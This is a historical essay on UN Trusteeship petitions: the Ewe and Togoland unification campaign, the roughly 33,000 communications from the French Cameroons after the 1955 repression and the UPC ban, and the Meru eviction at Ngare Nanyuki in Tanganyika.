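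Even Antor, who stood on the opposite side of the unification question, shared his fear of the Gold Coast. In December 1952 Antor told the Fourth Committee that Britain was steadily absorbing its part of Togoland into the Gold Coast. The two territories shared a legislature in which Togoland had a tiny minority of members, and an Executive Council in which it had none. He thought the trust territory's existence was at risk. Joining the two Togolands to each other and keeping both out of the Gold Coast would have removed this danger, and it fitted the trusteeship system far better than Ewe unification did. Antor wanted this, but France did not, although it would have met France's stated worry.

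The Americans looked for a middle course. Sayre, who had presided at Olympio's hearing and now represented the United States, spoke to Khalidy that month. According to a US State Department note, he told Khalidy that the proposed Joint Council was the most constructive step available if the governments strengthened its functions along lines Khalidy had suggested. It would give every group a way to put its views before the UN and the world. Khalidy said he would not object if the French and British stated that no solution was possible under present conditions, but he resented their constant efforts to put off a final settlement. He seems to have minded the delay more than the refusal. A plain "no" would have left the petitioners free to campaign against it, whereas a new council every year or two gave them a reason to wait.

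### From Ewe unification to Togoland unification

By 1952 the demand itself had changed, and several different plans competed under the name of unification.

| Plan | Whom it would join | Who supported it | Whom it would leave out or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe unification | Ewe of the Gold Coast and both Togolands | All-Ewe Conference, from 1946 | The northern peoples, unless they came in too |
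| Togoland unification | The whole of both trust territories | Joint Togoland Congress, Comité de l'unité togolaise and, as a first step, the All-Ewe Conference | Gold Coast Ewe, and northerners who did not want it |
| Union with the Gold Coast | British Togoland and perhaps the French territory | Gold Coast leaders and, by Antor's account, the British administration | French Togoland, if France kept it |
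| Separate development | Nobody | France, the Parti togolais du progrès | Ewe who wanted the border gone |

At the UN General Assembly's hearing of 10 December 1952, a Chinese delegate, S. S. Liu, asked Olympio to explain the shift. Olympio answered that his organisation had not changed its attitude but had "bowed to the facts". In the Trusteeship Council its representatives had heard repeatedly that Britain would not tolerate any discussion of the Gold Coast Ewe in the United Nations. The missions of 1949 and 1952 had both said that this part of the question was outside their competence. The All-Ewe Conference had therefore decided to ask first for the unification of the two Togolands, which would bring together at least three-quarters of the Ewe.

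The Ewe, whose land lay partly in a colony, had thus cut their demand to fit what the UN could examine. A movement for the Ewe could speak for people with one language and, by its own account, a common culture, but a movement for Togoland also had to speak for northerners and inherited a border that Germany had drawn. Opponents could now say with some justice that the petitioners did not represent the territory they wanted to unite, an objection that would have been much weaker against the original plan.

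### The Joint Council and the mission of 1952

At its 1951–52 session, the Assembly heard Olympio describe what he called the persecution of the Ewe under French rule, and adopted resolution 555 (VI). As he summarised it, the Assembly recommended that the Trusteeship Council send either a special mission or the next regular one to study every aspect of the problem. The mission was also to look into how the planned Joint Council worked and make recommendations that took account of the people's real wishes and interests.

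The Council chose the regular mission, which reached Lomé on 21 August 1952. Olympio accused the Council of delaying to give the governments time to crush the movement. He may have been wrong about the motive, but the timetable was tight. The mission had other territories to visit and, he said, a few weeks for both the inquiry and the report. By Antor's count, it had ten days in British Togoland.

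Accounts of what the mission found in the French zone differ. Olympio told the Fourth Committee that the new governor, Péchoux, had advised government and commercial employees to leave the unification movement or lose their jobs. Police had searched members' houses and seized petitions prepared for the mission. The governor refused the Comité a football ground for its rally, so the party moved it to a coconut plantation owned by its president. On the day the mission arrived, police and soldiers put down a crowd shouting for unification, and some people suffered broken arms and ribs. The governor closed the frontier to keep Ewe from the British side away from the rally. The mission's chairman, Peachey, declined to attend the rally, send anyone, or go to the frontier to meet those waiting there. According to Odame, some people in the French zone crossed into British Togoland to hand over their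 petitions.

These claims come from a party leader with a strong interest in making them, and he predicted that France would deny them all. Several include names, places and dates precise enough to check, and the mission had been in Lomé at the time. Olympio complained that it did not check them. Its report listed the most important incidents as "allegations" and printed the local authorities' comments beside them. He said the report reminded him of the Standing Committee on Petitions, where any fact an African put forward was treated as an allegation and the government's denial as the truth. He asked what use there was in a mission leaving New York if it was only going to collect petitions and denials.

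He was right that the mission had wasted its main advantage over the Standing Committee, since its four members were in Lomé and could have asked a doctor about the injuries. But the mission could not stay in the territory without the government's co-operation, and a dispute with the governor might have ended its work. Olympio reported that Peachey had admitted the mission could do nothing in the circumstances.

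Some of Olympio's answers were weak too. When Cooper of Liberia asked how the people of French Togoland could have elected him as their representative without a right of assembly, Olympio replied that his own party had chosen him. He also told Cooper that the people had no voice in their own affairs. But earlier in his statement he had mentioned a party colleague who sat in the Territorial Assembly, so there was an elected body of some kind. In 1947, however, he had described its predecessor as having no power to legislate or discuss politics.

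The Joint Council had fared no better than the Commission. Odame, a member, said the petitioners had wanted universal adult suffrage and equal seats for each territory, and had got neither. According to the summary record, he gave the membership as four from British Togoland and two from French Togoland. Since that division would have favoured his own side, his real objection must have been to the two members from French Togoland, who he said were under French control. The governments also wrote the agenda, and kept it so narrow that the Joint Council was useless. He suspected they meant it to fail, to show that Togolanders were unfit for independence.

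Five years of consultation had led the three petitioners to ask for more than the single Administering Power they had originally wanted. They now asked France and Britain to hand over their authority to a United Nations high commissioner, who would govern a united Togoland for five years before it became independent. Olympio reasoned that the two governments would never agree to unification as long as they controlled the country, so only independence could bring it about. If either government had taken the 1947 petition seriously, it could probably have kept a united Ewe territory under its own rule for many years.

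Olympio also asked the Committee what it expected his people to do if the UN did nothing, and whether they should riot and present it with a fait accompli. He rejected that course, saying they still trusted the Charter's promises.

Later that month the Assembly adopted resolution 652 (VII), which recommended that the two governments re-establish the Joint Council, or a similar body, with members elected directly by universal suffrage and secret ballot. This met Odame's complaint about elections almost exactly, but the resolution did not grant the demand for a high commissioner and was not binding on either government.

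### The position in 1960

The independence of the Gold Coast ultimately decided the Ewe question. In a UN-supervised plebiscite on 9 May 1956, voters in British Togoland chose to join the Gold Coast, which became independent as Ghana the following year. Supporters of unification asked the UN to revise the result, or at least to count the electoral districts separately, and warned of serious unrest. The UN refused, according to *Ghana's secessionist conflict has its genesis in colonialism*, an article in The Conversation.

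On 5 December 1956 the Fourth Committee voted by 58 to none, with 11 abstentions, to end British trusteeship. Antor and Olympio had again come to New York for the debate. K. A. Gbedemah, the Gold Coast's finance minister, had come too, according to *Future of British and French Togoland Trust Territories* (1956), a bulletin of the American Committee on Africa. The resolution's sponsors included Burma, India, Liberia and Haiti. The delegates of Liberia and Haiti had put sympathetic questions to Olympio four years earlier. It was much easier for anti-colonial governments to support a petitioner against France and Britain than against an African colony that was about to become independent.

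France made French Togoland an autonomous republic in 1956 (Heise 2024, *Loi-Cadre & the Autonomous Republic of Togoland (1956)*). Olympio's party won the 1958 elections, and he led the territory to independence as Togo on 27 April 1960.

| Request | Position by 1960 |
|---|---|
| One administration for all the Ewe (1947) | Gold Coast and British Togoland Ewe under Ghana, the others under Togo |
| A hearing and an investigation on the spot (1947) | Granted: hearings from 1947, missions in 1949, 1952 and 1955 |
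| An end to the border in trade and daily life (1947) | Some easing, then an international frontier between two states |
| A united Togoland after five years under the UN (1952) | Refused; each part left trusteeship separately |

Most of the Ewe whom the 1920 border had divided between the two Togolands were still separated. Those in British Togoland now shared a government with the Ewe of the Gold Coast. This was part of what the All-Ewe Conference had originally wanted, but it came about through the union that Antor had opposed.

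### Did the petitions fail?

Heise's *Securitising Decolonisation* (2024), a study of Togoland's road to independence, takes its title from the international relations term for presenting an issue as a threat that demands urgent treatment. Heise argues that the Ewe and Togoland movement had a privilege that no other dependent people could match. Its leaders used the language of insecurity to keep unification at the top of the trusteeship system's agenda for over a decade. The movement nevertheless fell silent because of what he calls colonial distortion, and unification never came.

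Some of the evidence fits this well. The 1949 mission wanted a solution in the interest of peace and stability, Olympio asked the Fourth Committee whether his people should riot, and the unification parties warned of unrest after the plebiscite. Pignon also appealed to security in West Africa when he argued for the opposite side to the Americans. Both sides found that members paid more attention to threats than to grievances about maize.

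The argument explains the attention the petitions received better than it explains the outcome. Britain and France would probably have refused whatever language the petitioners used, because each stood to lose territory and neither had to accept a UN recommendation. The movement also had real opponents in Togoland, and it weakened its case when it extended its claim to the north. "Silencing", the word in Heise's subtitle, fits the seized petitions and the closed frontier, if Olympio's account of them is right, but it is less apt for men who spoke to the UN in 1947, 1952, 1956 and several years in between.

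A paper from the Leibniz-Zentrum Moderner Orient, a research institute in Berlin, takes a more favourable view of the system. It concludes that trusteeship widened the room for political action in Togoland, whereas restrictive policies in the Cameroons curtailed the independence movement. Olympio's career supports this. By his own account, the French administration regarded him as a liar and a subversive, yet he could travel to New York, say so in public, go home and win an election. The Ewe petitions probably did more for self-government in French Togoland than for unification, although their effect cannot be separated from that of the neighbouring Gold Coast's example.

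The unification question persisted after the Council lost interest in it. Heise (2021) describes how, in 2017, the Ghanaian authorities arrested campaigners for a state of "Western Togoland", which would consist largely of Ghana's Volta Region. The campaigners' T-shirts carried the anniversary of the plebiscite and the words "OUR DAY".

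## What happened when petitions came in tens of thousands from the French Cameroons?

In early 1956 about 33,000 letters, lists and memoranda from the French Cameroons were waiting at UN headquarters, more than all the petitions the Trusteeship Council dealt with from every territory between 1947 and 1966. The Council eventually accepted 506 of the Cameroonian documents for individual examination. France had outlawed the party many of the senders belonged to, so delegates also had to decide whether a banned party could still petition.

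### The UPC and its allies

The Union des populations du Cameroun (UPC) was the party for which Ruben Um Nyobe had argued for unification and independence before the Fourth Committee in 1952. It worked with a youth organisation, the Jeunesse démocratique du Cameroun (JDC), and a women's organisation, the Union démocratique des femmes camerounaises (UDEFEC). Local committees or branches of all three wrote to the UN themselves. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions from the Bureau of the Union democratique des femmes camerounaises* (1955) was a single resolution that answered both UDEFEC's central bureau and one of its regional branches. Another resolution (UN Trusteeship Council, 1957) dealt with letters from UPC committees in the Bamiléké region and in Paris, and from Cameroonian students in Toulouse.

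UDEFEC's petitions are one of the largest bodies of political writing by African women from the years of decolonisation. In *Petitioning for our Rights, Fighting for our Nation*, the historian Meredith Terretta uses them, along with archives and interviews, to argue that thousands of women played an essential part in the UPC's movement. She also argues that UDEFEC reached across class, education and ethnicity and made nationalism popular in the countryside as well as the towns.

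According to Terretta (2013), activists in the trust territories argued in their petitions that self-determination was a human right. They cited the Charter, the trusteeship agreements and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which applied to everyone whatever the status of their territory. The UPC also had a tactical reason to send many petitions, because the French delegate had dismissed it in 1952 as a party that spoke for very few people.

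### The violence of 1955 and the ban

Petitioners wrote that the repression began on 24 April 1955 at Bafoussam, in the west of the territory. The worst violence came on 25 and 26 May in Douala and Yaoundé, the two main cities, and it continued into June in Mungo, a region of coffee and banana planters. UPC supporters described shootings, looted houses and mass arrests by police and by French colonial troops from Chad. Two widows in Douala wrote that the authorities were pressing them to say that the UPC had killed their husbands.

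A traders' union attributed the unrest in Yaoundé to economic causes. It said the annual trading licence fee had risen from 4,520 francs in 1952 to 11,040 in 1955, and market dues from 100 francs a month to 9,000. It also said that in May 1955 the authorities expelled more than 150 traders from the market and confiscated their goods. Mathieu Boutché, writing from prison, claimed that the territorial assembly had raised the fees because the traders financed the UPC, and that this led to the events of 26 May.

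On 13 July 1955 the French government dissolved the UPC, the JDC and UDEFEC. In a petition that the UN Trusteeship Council circulated, the organisations' defenders argued that the decree rested on a French law against armed groups, that the UPC was a liberation movement and not an armed group, and that the ministers in Paris had no jurisdiction because the Cameroons was not French territory. France could fairly answer the argument about jurisdiction by citing the "integral part" clause of the trusteeship agreement, which Um Nyobe had wanted removed. The Council had no independent means of establishing whether the UPC was an armed group.

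### The mission of 1955

A Visiting Mission reached the two Cameroons in October 1955 and spent 32 days in the French territory. Max Dorsinville of Haiti led the mission, whose other members came from Belgium, China and the United States. Many people had prepared for its arrival, and the surviving summaries of 32 property claims from Loum, in Mungo, include letters to the chairman dated from August onwards. Several of the claims share phrases such as "destroyed by the colonialists and their lackeys", and most end with the same political requests. Twenty of the 32 writers asked for immediate unification and independence, nineteen for a Cameroonian government under a UN High Commissioner, and sixteen for an end to the trusteeship agreement.

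The UPC's network helped people to write, including some who could not have written without help. Christine Tebana, a UDEFEC member who was hiding in the bush, signed with a thumbprint. One of the three letters sent in her name gave the political wishes of her local committee. Another listed what she had lost when police or soldiers wrecked her home: a sewing machine, a gramophone, her savings, and a field of maize, peanuts and bananas. She had no news of her children, who were six and seven.

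The mission refused the communications that came through the dissolved organisations. The Council's rules required it to forward only the petitions it accepted, so it had no duty to forward these. The mission could reasonably fear that taking a package from an illegal party would look like recognition, and it needed France's co-operation to travel. But the senders were individuals, some of them widows with claims of their own, and the rules let anyone petition. Earlier that year the Council had refused to hear three petitioners from the territory and suggested that they see this mission instead.

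The refused papers still reached the UN in New York, mostly in large packages. They joined other communications that the mission had accepted but could not read one by one. According to the United Nations supplement for these years, the mission had taken the contents of these other communications into account "to some extent" in its report.

Foreign sympathisers also passed complaints to the UN. In October 1955 the Women's International Democratic Federation (1955), a pro-Soviet body in Berlin that claimed to speak for 140 million women, sent it a memorandum on repression in the Cameroons, based on documents from Cameroonian women. This got around a local ban, but it also made the complaints easier to dismiss as communist propaganda.

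### Sorting 33,026 papers

The usual sorting procedure could not handle so many petitions, and in February 1956 the Secretary-General asked the Council what to do. The Council appointed a committee of two members, India and Australia, which administered trust territories. With the Secretariat's help, the committee surveyed the papers, counted about 33,026, and divided them by subject. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Final report of the Committee on Communications from the Cameroons* (1956) sets out the categories. The Council then decided how to treat them.

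| Subject | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Immediate unification and independence | Taken into account at the next examination of the territory |
| Support for the French administration | The same |
| The May violence, its aftermath and the ban | Covered by an earlier resolution on the violence, which the Council reaffirmed |
| Property lost in the violence | Individual examination of personal claims |
| Other matters, such as roads, schools, taxes and cocoa prices | Individual examination of personal complaints; the rest at the next examination of the territory |

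The two delegates and their staff then went through everything again, looking for complaints of a specific or personal kind. They found 629, fewer than one paper in fifty. They judged 123 of these too vague or inconsequential to pursue. Some had no signature, or an illegible one, and no address. The other 506 became petitions. (The digitised text of the United Nations supplement has 125 in place of 123, but only 123 and 506 add up to 629.)

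The committee dated its final report 4 June 1956, and the Council decided on it four days later, on the second day of its summer session. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Trusteeship Council 18th session official records 702nd meeting* (1956) is five pages long.

The Council had therefore decided how to treat some 32,000 general papers without any delegate outside the committee needing to read one. They were to be "taken into account" at the next examination of the territory, in the spring of 1957, almost two years after the violence. The agenda for the previous examination, in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Seventeenth Session Official Records*, gives an idea of what this meant. It lists 43 documents of general petitions as one of three items for the same debate, between the French annual report and the Visiting Mission's report.

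### What the 506 petitioners described

Of the 506 petitions, 364 were claims for lost property, 235 of them from Mungo. Another 60 mostly concerned relatives who had disappeared or whom soldiers or police had allegedly killed, wounded or imprisoned. The remaining 82 covered land, chiefs' pay, dismissals and many other subjects.

Some property claims were very detailed. Bogne Jean, a planter, wrote that troops had beaten him, searched his hut and taken a sewing machine, four bed-covers and 400,000 francs in cash. Kamga Elias, a trader, listed the number of rooms in each of his six huts, which of them had iron roofs, and a total loss of more than nine million francs. An investigator could have checked some of this, since a burned house leaves a cement floor. The large sums of cash that appear in many of the lists would have been much harder to prove.

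The letters about relatives were shorter. Pauline Simo's husband went out during the curfew in Douala to fetch a doctor for their sick child, and soldiers seized him. One of the soldiers later told her they had killed him along with eleven others. The child died six days after him. Konica Djiapdemkie's husband did not come home from work on 25 May, and a month later a fireman told her that her husband was buried in a common grave. Women wrote about half of these sixty petitions, which fits Terretta's account of how far nationalism had spread among women.

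Some of the evidence was unreliable. The committee printed two petitions under the name of Ngo Bata Martine, from the Ngambé area. According to one, the French killed her husband on 26 May. According to the other, they imprisoned him on 28 May, and he fell ill after beatings and died in September. Perhaps two helpers wrote down her story and one made a mistake, or perhaps somebody embellished it. Georges Matip feared that two of his brothers had died in a massacre, but according to a note in the committee's report, both had recently corresponded with the UN.

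Errors of this kind are a reason to investigate claims rather than ignore them, and later research makes the general picture more credible. The France Cameroon Commission, a group of French and Cameroonian researchers, found that the French authorities' repression included torture, executions, disappearances and the destruction of villages. The two massacres it names in its summary took place at Ékité in December 1956 and in May 1960, so they cannot confirm what people wrote in 1955. One of the sixty letters came from a planter in a village called Ékité, near Edéa, who reported that a chief he knew had died in prison after an unnecessary operation.

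### How the ban changed the procedure

Early in 1956 the Council also had difficulty examining petitions that UPC bodies had sent before the ban. Some members of the Standing Committee on Petitions thought that the Council could no longer communicate with organisations that had lost their legal standing, but that rule 90 still obliged the committee to make a recommendation on every petition.

Belgium's delegate proposed a way to do both. The committee would leave out its usual opening, which drew the petitioner's attention to the government's observations, and only note that France had made them, so the resolution would answer the petition without addressing anyone. The committee agreed by four votes to two in each case. Only three of its six members administered trust territories, so at least one of the others must have voted for the proposal.

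The Belgian solution at least kept the petitions on the agenda, but it was weak because the organisations had been legal when they wrote. France had dissolved them while their complaints against it were pending, and the Council let the dissolution determine whether they got an answer. The rules on who could petition did not require an organisation to be legal under the Administering Authority's own law.

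The UN's letters to petitioners caused a similar problem. On 17 February 1956 the Trusteeship Council adopted *Petitions from the General Assembly of the Union des populations du Cameroun* (1956), a resolution on petitions from a party congress at Bafang and several local committees. At the same meeting the Secretary-General reported that letters to such bodies were coming back undelivered, and he later followed a French suggestion to write to the signatories instead. This was sensible, but by then some of them were in prison or in hiding. Petitioners also alleged that the French had blocked the post and issued warrants to seize correspondence. If so, a UN letter to a private address could draw the authorities' attention to the recipient.

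Three of the dissolved parties asked to speak at the same session. The Council refused by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, because France had declared the organisations illegal. This was a stronger reason to refuse a hearing, which the Council could grant or deny as it chose, than to reject a written petition. But in refusing, the Council adopted France's judgement of its opponents, even though its role was to supervise France's conduct. The Council heard other petitioners from the French Cameroons that summer and made recommendations to France afterwards.

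### The governments stop replying

The next ban came on the British side of the border, where many UPC members had taken refuge. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Four petitions concerning the dissolution of three organizations in the Cameroons* (1957), the petitioners protested that the British had dissolved the UPC, the JDC and UDEFEC there on 3 June 1957, arrested and deported their leaders, and seized their funds. In December the United Kingdom told the Council that it would not recognise petitions dated after 30 May 1957 from members or branches of the UPC and its affiliates, and would send no observations on them.

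France had taken the same position on its own territory. It regretted that it could not consider a document from an organisation prohibited by law, or from a person claiming to belong to one. This went further than its 1956 proposal that the UN write to the individual signatories, which treated a petition as the act of the people who had signed it. Now a signatory's membership was a reason not to answer. On a literal reading, a woman looking for her missing husband could lose her chance of a reply by mentioning that she belonged to UDEFEC, as several of the 1955 writers did.

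According to the United Nations supplement for 1957 to 1959, the committee did not examine 82 petitions in early 1958 because the two governments would not comment on them, and it examined another 28 only in part. The Council decided to draw the General Assembly's attention to the matter, but did not decide to examine the petitions without the governments' comments. When the same thing happened to 59 petitions in 1959, the Soviet delegate thought the Council should examine them anyway.

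France and Britain had chosen whom to ban, and by banning them they also ended their obligation to answer them, although a government that believes it faces an armed rebellion has some reason not to correspond with the rebels. Petitions protesting the ban were the most certain to go without a reply.

### What became of the 506

The Trusteeship Council already had a long backlog when it accepted the 506 petitions in the summer of 1956, and it dealt with no specific petitions from the French Cameroons at that session. In its next two sessions it dealt with 164 petitions from all the territories, so at least 340 of the 506 must still have been waiting in July 1957. By then the Council had received more than 4,500 further communications about the French Cameroons.

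That July the Council created the Committee on Classification of Communications. The Committee reviewed the petitions awaiting examination, nearly all of them from the French Cameroons, and found almost half inadmissible because they belonged before the courts. The UN's accounts do not report separately on the 506, but more than two-thirds of them were property claims, which were obvious candidates for rejection on this ground because a court can award damages.

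If that is what happened, the advice was of little use to people in Loum. Seventeen of the 32 claimants there had asked for arrest warrants against party members to be cancelled, and several wrote from hiding and would have risked arrest by going to court to sue the army. The troops they accused served the same government as the prosecutors, and the France Cameroon Commission describes the justice system of the time as racialised and unequal.

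Petitions that did get an individual examination often received an answer the Council had given before. A UN Trusteeship Council working paper for the Standing Committee records France's reply to a petition that mentioned the case of Isaac Mouchili Foumbot. France said that it had already supplied full observations, and it listed the numbers of the earlier documents. This saved work where the facts were the same, but a petitioner who wrote again to dispute the first reply received the same reply.

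In the summer of 1959, a few months before the French Cameroons became independent, the Council dealt with 841 specific petitions from all territories, more than in the previous five sessions together. The Soviet delegate complained that over 700 of them, from the French Cameroons, had received resolutions without a real examination, and blamed both France and the Standing Committee. France replied that it had inquired into the petitions and sent a special representative. The committee's chairman said that it had kept strictly to the rules. The Soviet delegate and the chairman could both have been right, because the rules did not say how much time a delegate had to spend on a petition, and a ten-week session left very little time for each one.

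The general petitions may have had more influence, though that influence is hard to trace. In early 1958 the Council invited France and the Cameroonian government, which by then ran many of the territory's internal affairs, to restore normal conditions in the areas affected by the repression. The General Assembly had recognised in two resolutions that order needed restoring. Neither body suggested lifting the ban as a way to do this.

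### The risks of writing

Philippe Ngassa of Obala reported the clearest case of reprisal. He wrote that police had arrested and ill-treated a child who had handed petitions to the Visiting Mission when it arrived in Yaoundé. Cecile Bup wrote that police arrested her husband, who had sent the UN a petition, on 13 October 1955 and beat him for his opinions. Nobody independent appears to have checked either account. In most other cases it is impossible to separate punishment for petitioning from punishment for belonging to the UPC, because the petitioners were also members.

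The UN's handling of the petitions added to the danger. In the annexes to its 1956 report, the committee on the Cameroons communications printed petitioners' names, villages and party offices, and sometimes that they were in hiding. One entry names a UPC official whom a magistrate in Douala wanted to arrest, and gives his address as Kumba, in the British Cameroons. France sat on the Council and received its documents. Few of these petitioners can have known about the procedure for withholding a name, and the committee did not apply it on its own initiative.

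Village chiefs who depended on the administration for their posts also had reasons to be careful. Hiag Théodore, paramount chief of Bikok, welcomed the Visiting Mission with a courteous list of requests for schools, dispensaries and roads, and did not mention any threats. In a separate letter, a group of village chiefs said that the authorities had threatened to dismiss him for refusing to take part in the "colonialist terror". They added that chiefs and officials mostly did not express even their own opinions to the UN, and asked for a referendum instead.

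The title of *Cameroonian Nationalists Go Global* (Terretta 2010) indicates that after the ban the UPC continued its campaign from the forest and from abroad, above all from Accra, the capital of newly independent Ghana. Petitioners also kept going to New York. According to a United Nations record from autumn 1958, one told the Fourth Committee that the UN itself bore responsibility for the tragedy of the previous three years. Soon afterwards the Trusteeship Council voted on three requests for hearings about the French Cameroons, refusing one by seven votes to five and the other two by seven to six. Opponents argued that the petitioners had already spoken at length to the Fourth Committee.

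## What came of petitions about land, self-government and nuclear tests?

Most petitioners received a letter in reply, and few governments changed policy because of a petition. The UN spent far more time on the Meru of Tanganyika, the leaders of Western Samoa and the people of the Marshall Islands, so their cases are a fairer test of what a petition could achieve.

| | Meru | Western Samoa | Marshall Islands |
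|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | To keep, and later to recover, their land at Ngare Nanyuki | Self-government | An end to nuclear tests |
| Date of petition | August 1951 | 18 November 1946 | 20 April 1954 |
| Council's decision | 22 July 1952 | 5 December 1947 | 15 July 1954 |
| What the Administering Authority did in between | Evicted them | Invited an inquiry and worked on reforms | Finished its series of tests |
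| Did the petitioners get it? | No | Yes, by stages, with independence in 1962 | No, but the United States accepted their precautions |

### The Meru and Ngare Nanyuki

The Meru lived on the slopes of Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika, above a ring of farms that the German colonial government had given to European settlers. After the First World War the British let them buy back two of these farms at Ngare Nanyuki, on the north-eastern side of the mountain. Kirilo Japhet, who spoke for the Meru in New York, held up a book of receipts and told the UN Trusteeship Council that people had paid in instalments, some of them in cows and sheep. He said they had been surprised to have to buy land that the Germans had taken without paying.

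In 1947 a judge, Mark Wilson, published a plan for separating European and African land around Mount Meru and Kilimanjaro. He proposed a single block of European ranches between the two mountains, which would include land where the Meru lived at Ngare Nanyuki. The government justified this by saying that ranchers could control cattle disease only in a continuous block. Much of what is known about the local side of the dispute comes from the CIA's *Meru* (1953), a letter from Arusha that ended up in the agency's files. Its writer mostly sided with the government, but thought the scheme assumed that Africans could not ranch to European standards. Meru farmers nearby were growing coffee as well as their European neighbours did.

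On paper, the Meru were to receive a good deal of land in return. The British observations, in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika* (1952), list 11,196 acres of European and mission land for tribal use and some 159,000 acres of new land on the lower slopes. The displaced families would move to Kingori, nine to twenty miles away, where the government was laying a water pipeline and building cattle dips. It offered them free transport, food while they settled in, compensation and a year without tax.

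The main dispute was whether the Meru had agreed to any of this. The British told the Council that the "Native Authority" had accepted the scheme, which meant that one man, Chief Sante, had reluctantly accepted it. In August 1950 Sante forwarded his elders' objections to the Provincial Commissioner. Japhet said that two months earlier the District Commissioner, Forbes, had looked through the records and told a meeting that the land belonged to the Meru. Forbes then left, and his predecessor came back and told the Meru to go. According to the letter from Arusha, the local officers had opposed the scheme, and people there blamed a group of settlers with supporters in the Veterinary Department.

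### The eviction

The Meru Citizens' Union, which led the resistance, appealed to the Trusteeship Council in August 1951. A UN Visiting Mission came to Arusha on 14 September and took petitions, but did not visit the land. The Meru then asked the government to wait until the UN had replied. On 31 October the District Commissioner answered that the government could not wait, and enclosed copies of the eviction law that the Legislative Council was expected to pass that day.

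Between 17 November and 12 December, officials and police cleared the area. They carried off the contents of the houses, impounded the livestock and destroyed almost 500 huts. The Meru had decided not to resist, and many sat under the trees at a distance and watched.

The British government sent its observations on the petition on 22 December, ten days after the operation ended, but did not mention the operation. It described the removal as still to come, referred to "the people at present living in" the area, and proposed that the Council take no action. Officials may have drafted the text earlier and not updated it, but a delegate relying on this account that January would have thought the huts were still standing. The government also stated that nobody had protested until very recently, which is hard to reconcile with the chief's letter of 1950.

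### Japhet's journey

The Union's lawyer, Earle Seaton, a Jamaican with a practice in Moshi, reached New York first. The Meru also wanted to send one of their own people, Japhet. He told the Council that the District Commissioner had taken away his health certificates and sent a plain-clothes detective after him, and that officials had confiscated the permits and the book in which the Union recorded contributions to his fare. On 30 June, the day the Council took up the petition, the Provincial Commissioner told him there was no point in going because the Council had finished with it.

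In July the Chief Secretary telegraphed that the petitions committee had adopted a resolution on 9 July, "which concludes the matter". This was wrong too, since the committee could only recommend a resolution to the Council. Japhet ignored the advice to stay at home, arrived on 17 July and spoke on the 21st.

He said that the government's side, with about 120 police, acted with military thoroughness, pouring petrol on stored grain and burning animals inside the houses. He also said that a woman gave birth in the bush after officials burned her home, that the child died four days later, and that a sick man died after being put on a lorry.

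By the time Japhet addressed the Fourth Committee that autumn, he was claiming 64 deaths and the loss of 11,000 animals. The writer in Arusha called this false and thought that any real hardship came from the tribe's refusal to accept help. The writer had visited the resettlement area but had not witnessed the eviction. Still, the increase in the number of deaths Japhet claimed counts against him. No UN party went back to check the claims. The mission had left two months before the police arrived, and the next was not due until 1954.

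The two sides gave different numbers largely because they were measuring different areas, and each chose the one that suited it. The British counted about 1,500 people on two farms covering 5,800 acres. Japhet said 3,000 people and 78,000 acres, figures that the Arusha writer also called false. Japhet explained to the Fourth Committee that the government had cleared the whole Northern Meru Reserve, of which the two farms were only a part, and that about a quarter of the evicted people had lived on them. Chief Sante had put the population at nearly 3,000 in 1950. The petition plainly exaggerated when it gave the number as 3,000 families.

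### What the Council decided

On 22 July 1952 the Council adopted resolution 468 (XI) by eight votes to one. The Soviet Union voted against it, and the United Kingdom and El Salvador abstained. Hansard (1952), the record of the British Parliament, contains the operative text.

The resolution began, as usual, by drawing the petitioners' attention to the British observations. The Council then regretted that the government had moved the Meru and had used force to do it, but accepted that the wider scheme benefited most Africans in the district. It urged generous compensation and help with new huts. It also laid down that, in future schemes, nobody should move a settled African community without "a clear expression of their collective consent".

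This was a good principle, and the government had just broken it, but the Council did not recommend giving the land back. It recommended that the government intensify its "educational campaign" to convince the Meru that moving was desirable. The Meru had held out through three years of such explanations, so it is doubtful that more would have persuaded them.

The Governor of Tanganyika told his Legislative Council that there was "nothing in the resolution which conflicts with the policy" he was already pursuing. He was nearly right, because the government had already offered most of the practical help, though the resolution embarrassed it somewhat. In London, the Labour MP Fenner Brockway had asked whether the UN's own mission had advised against eviction because Africans opposed it. The colonial secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, had said only that the British delegate had received no special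 instructions and had stated the facts, as with all petitions (Hansard, 16 July).

### A majority that was not enough

The Meru then took their case to the Fourth Committee. The UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952) records a longer hearing. Scott of New Zealand asked how land so close to Ngare Nanyuki could be so much worse. Japhet replied that the mountain was steep, and that forests on the upper slopes drew rain while Kingori lay in the grassland below, with no river. When other delegates asked about the courts, he answered that the government had passed a special law for the eviction, so a judge could not have stopped it.

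He also complicated the British claim that Europeans had given up more land than Africans. Most of the European farms that went to the Meru had stood empty, he said, because their German owners had left or the British had removed them. Only one owner, a Mrs Thomasius, was living on her farm, and the High Court had awarded her compensation.

W. A. C. Mathieson, replying for the United Kingdom, asked the Committee to keep a sense of proportion, since the move affected 1,500 people in a territory of eight million. He said his government was trying to build a nation, while the petitioners clung to poor land out of sentiment. He argued that it did not matter how few Europeans would replace them, because ranching needed money and skill rather than large numbers of people. He pointed out that the Council had also rejected a European farmer's petition, and that European, Indian and African members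 of the Legislative Council, whom the Governor had appointed, had approved the government's account.

Mathieson's strongest argument was that a government cannot redistribute land if every group can veto its own part of the plan. He did not explain why the people made to leave without their consent were the ones who had already paid for their farms. He ended by warning that an Assembly resolution would force his government either to abandon its policy or to carry on in defiance of it.

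The Committee was not persuaded and voted 32 to 17, with three abstentions, for a draft inviting Britain to return the land immediately and compensate the Meru for their losses. The draft also recommended that Britain suspend any redistribution plan involving forcible eviction. Lyttelton told the Commons on 10 December that the full Assembly had yet to consider the draft, and that the trusteeship agreement gave the United Kingdom full powers of administration in any case (Hansard).

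The Fourth Committee approved the draft by 32 votes to 17. The committee decided by simple majority, but Article 18 of the Charter requires two-thirds of the members present and voting for Assembly decisions on the operation of the trusteeship system. If every delegation had voted the same way in the Assembly, the draft would have failed, because the Meru's supporters needed 34 votes against 17 opponents.

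The Assembly dealt with the Meru land case on Sunday 21 December, in a meeting meant to clear thirteen items before delegates went home (UN General Assembly (1952)). It rejected both the call to return the land and a milder text that expressed regret and invited Britain to consider using part of the area to train the Meru in modern cattle-raising. The Council's July resolution therefore remained the UN's final decision on the case.

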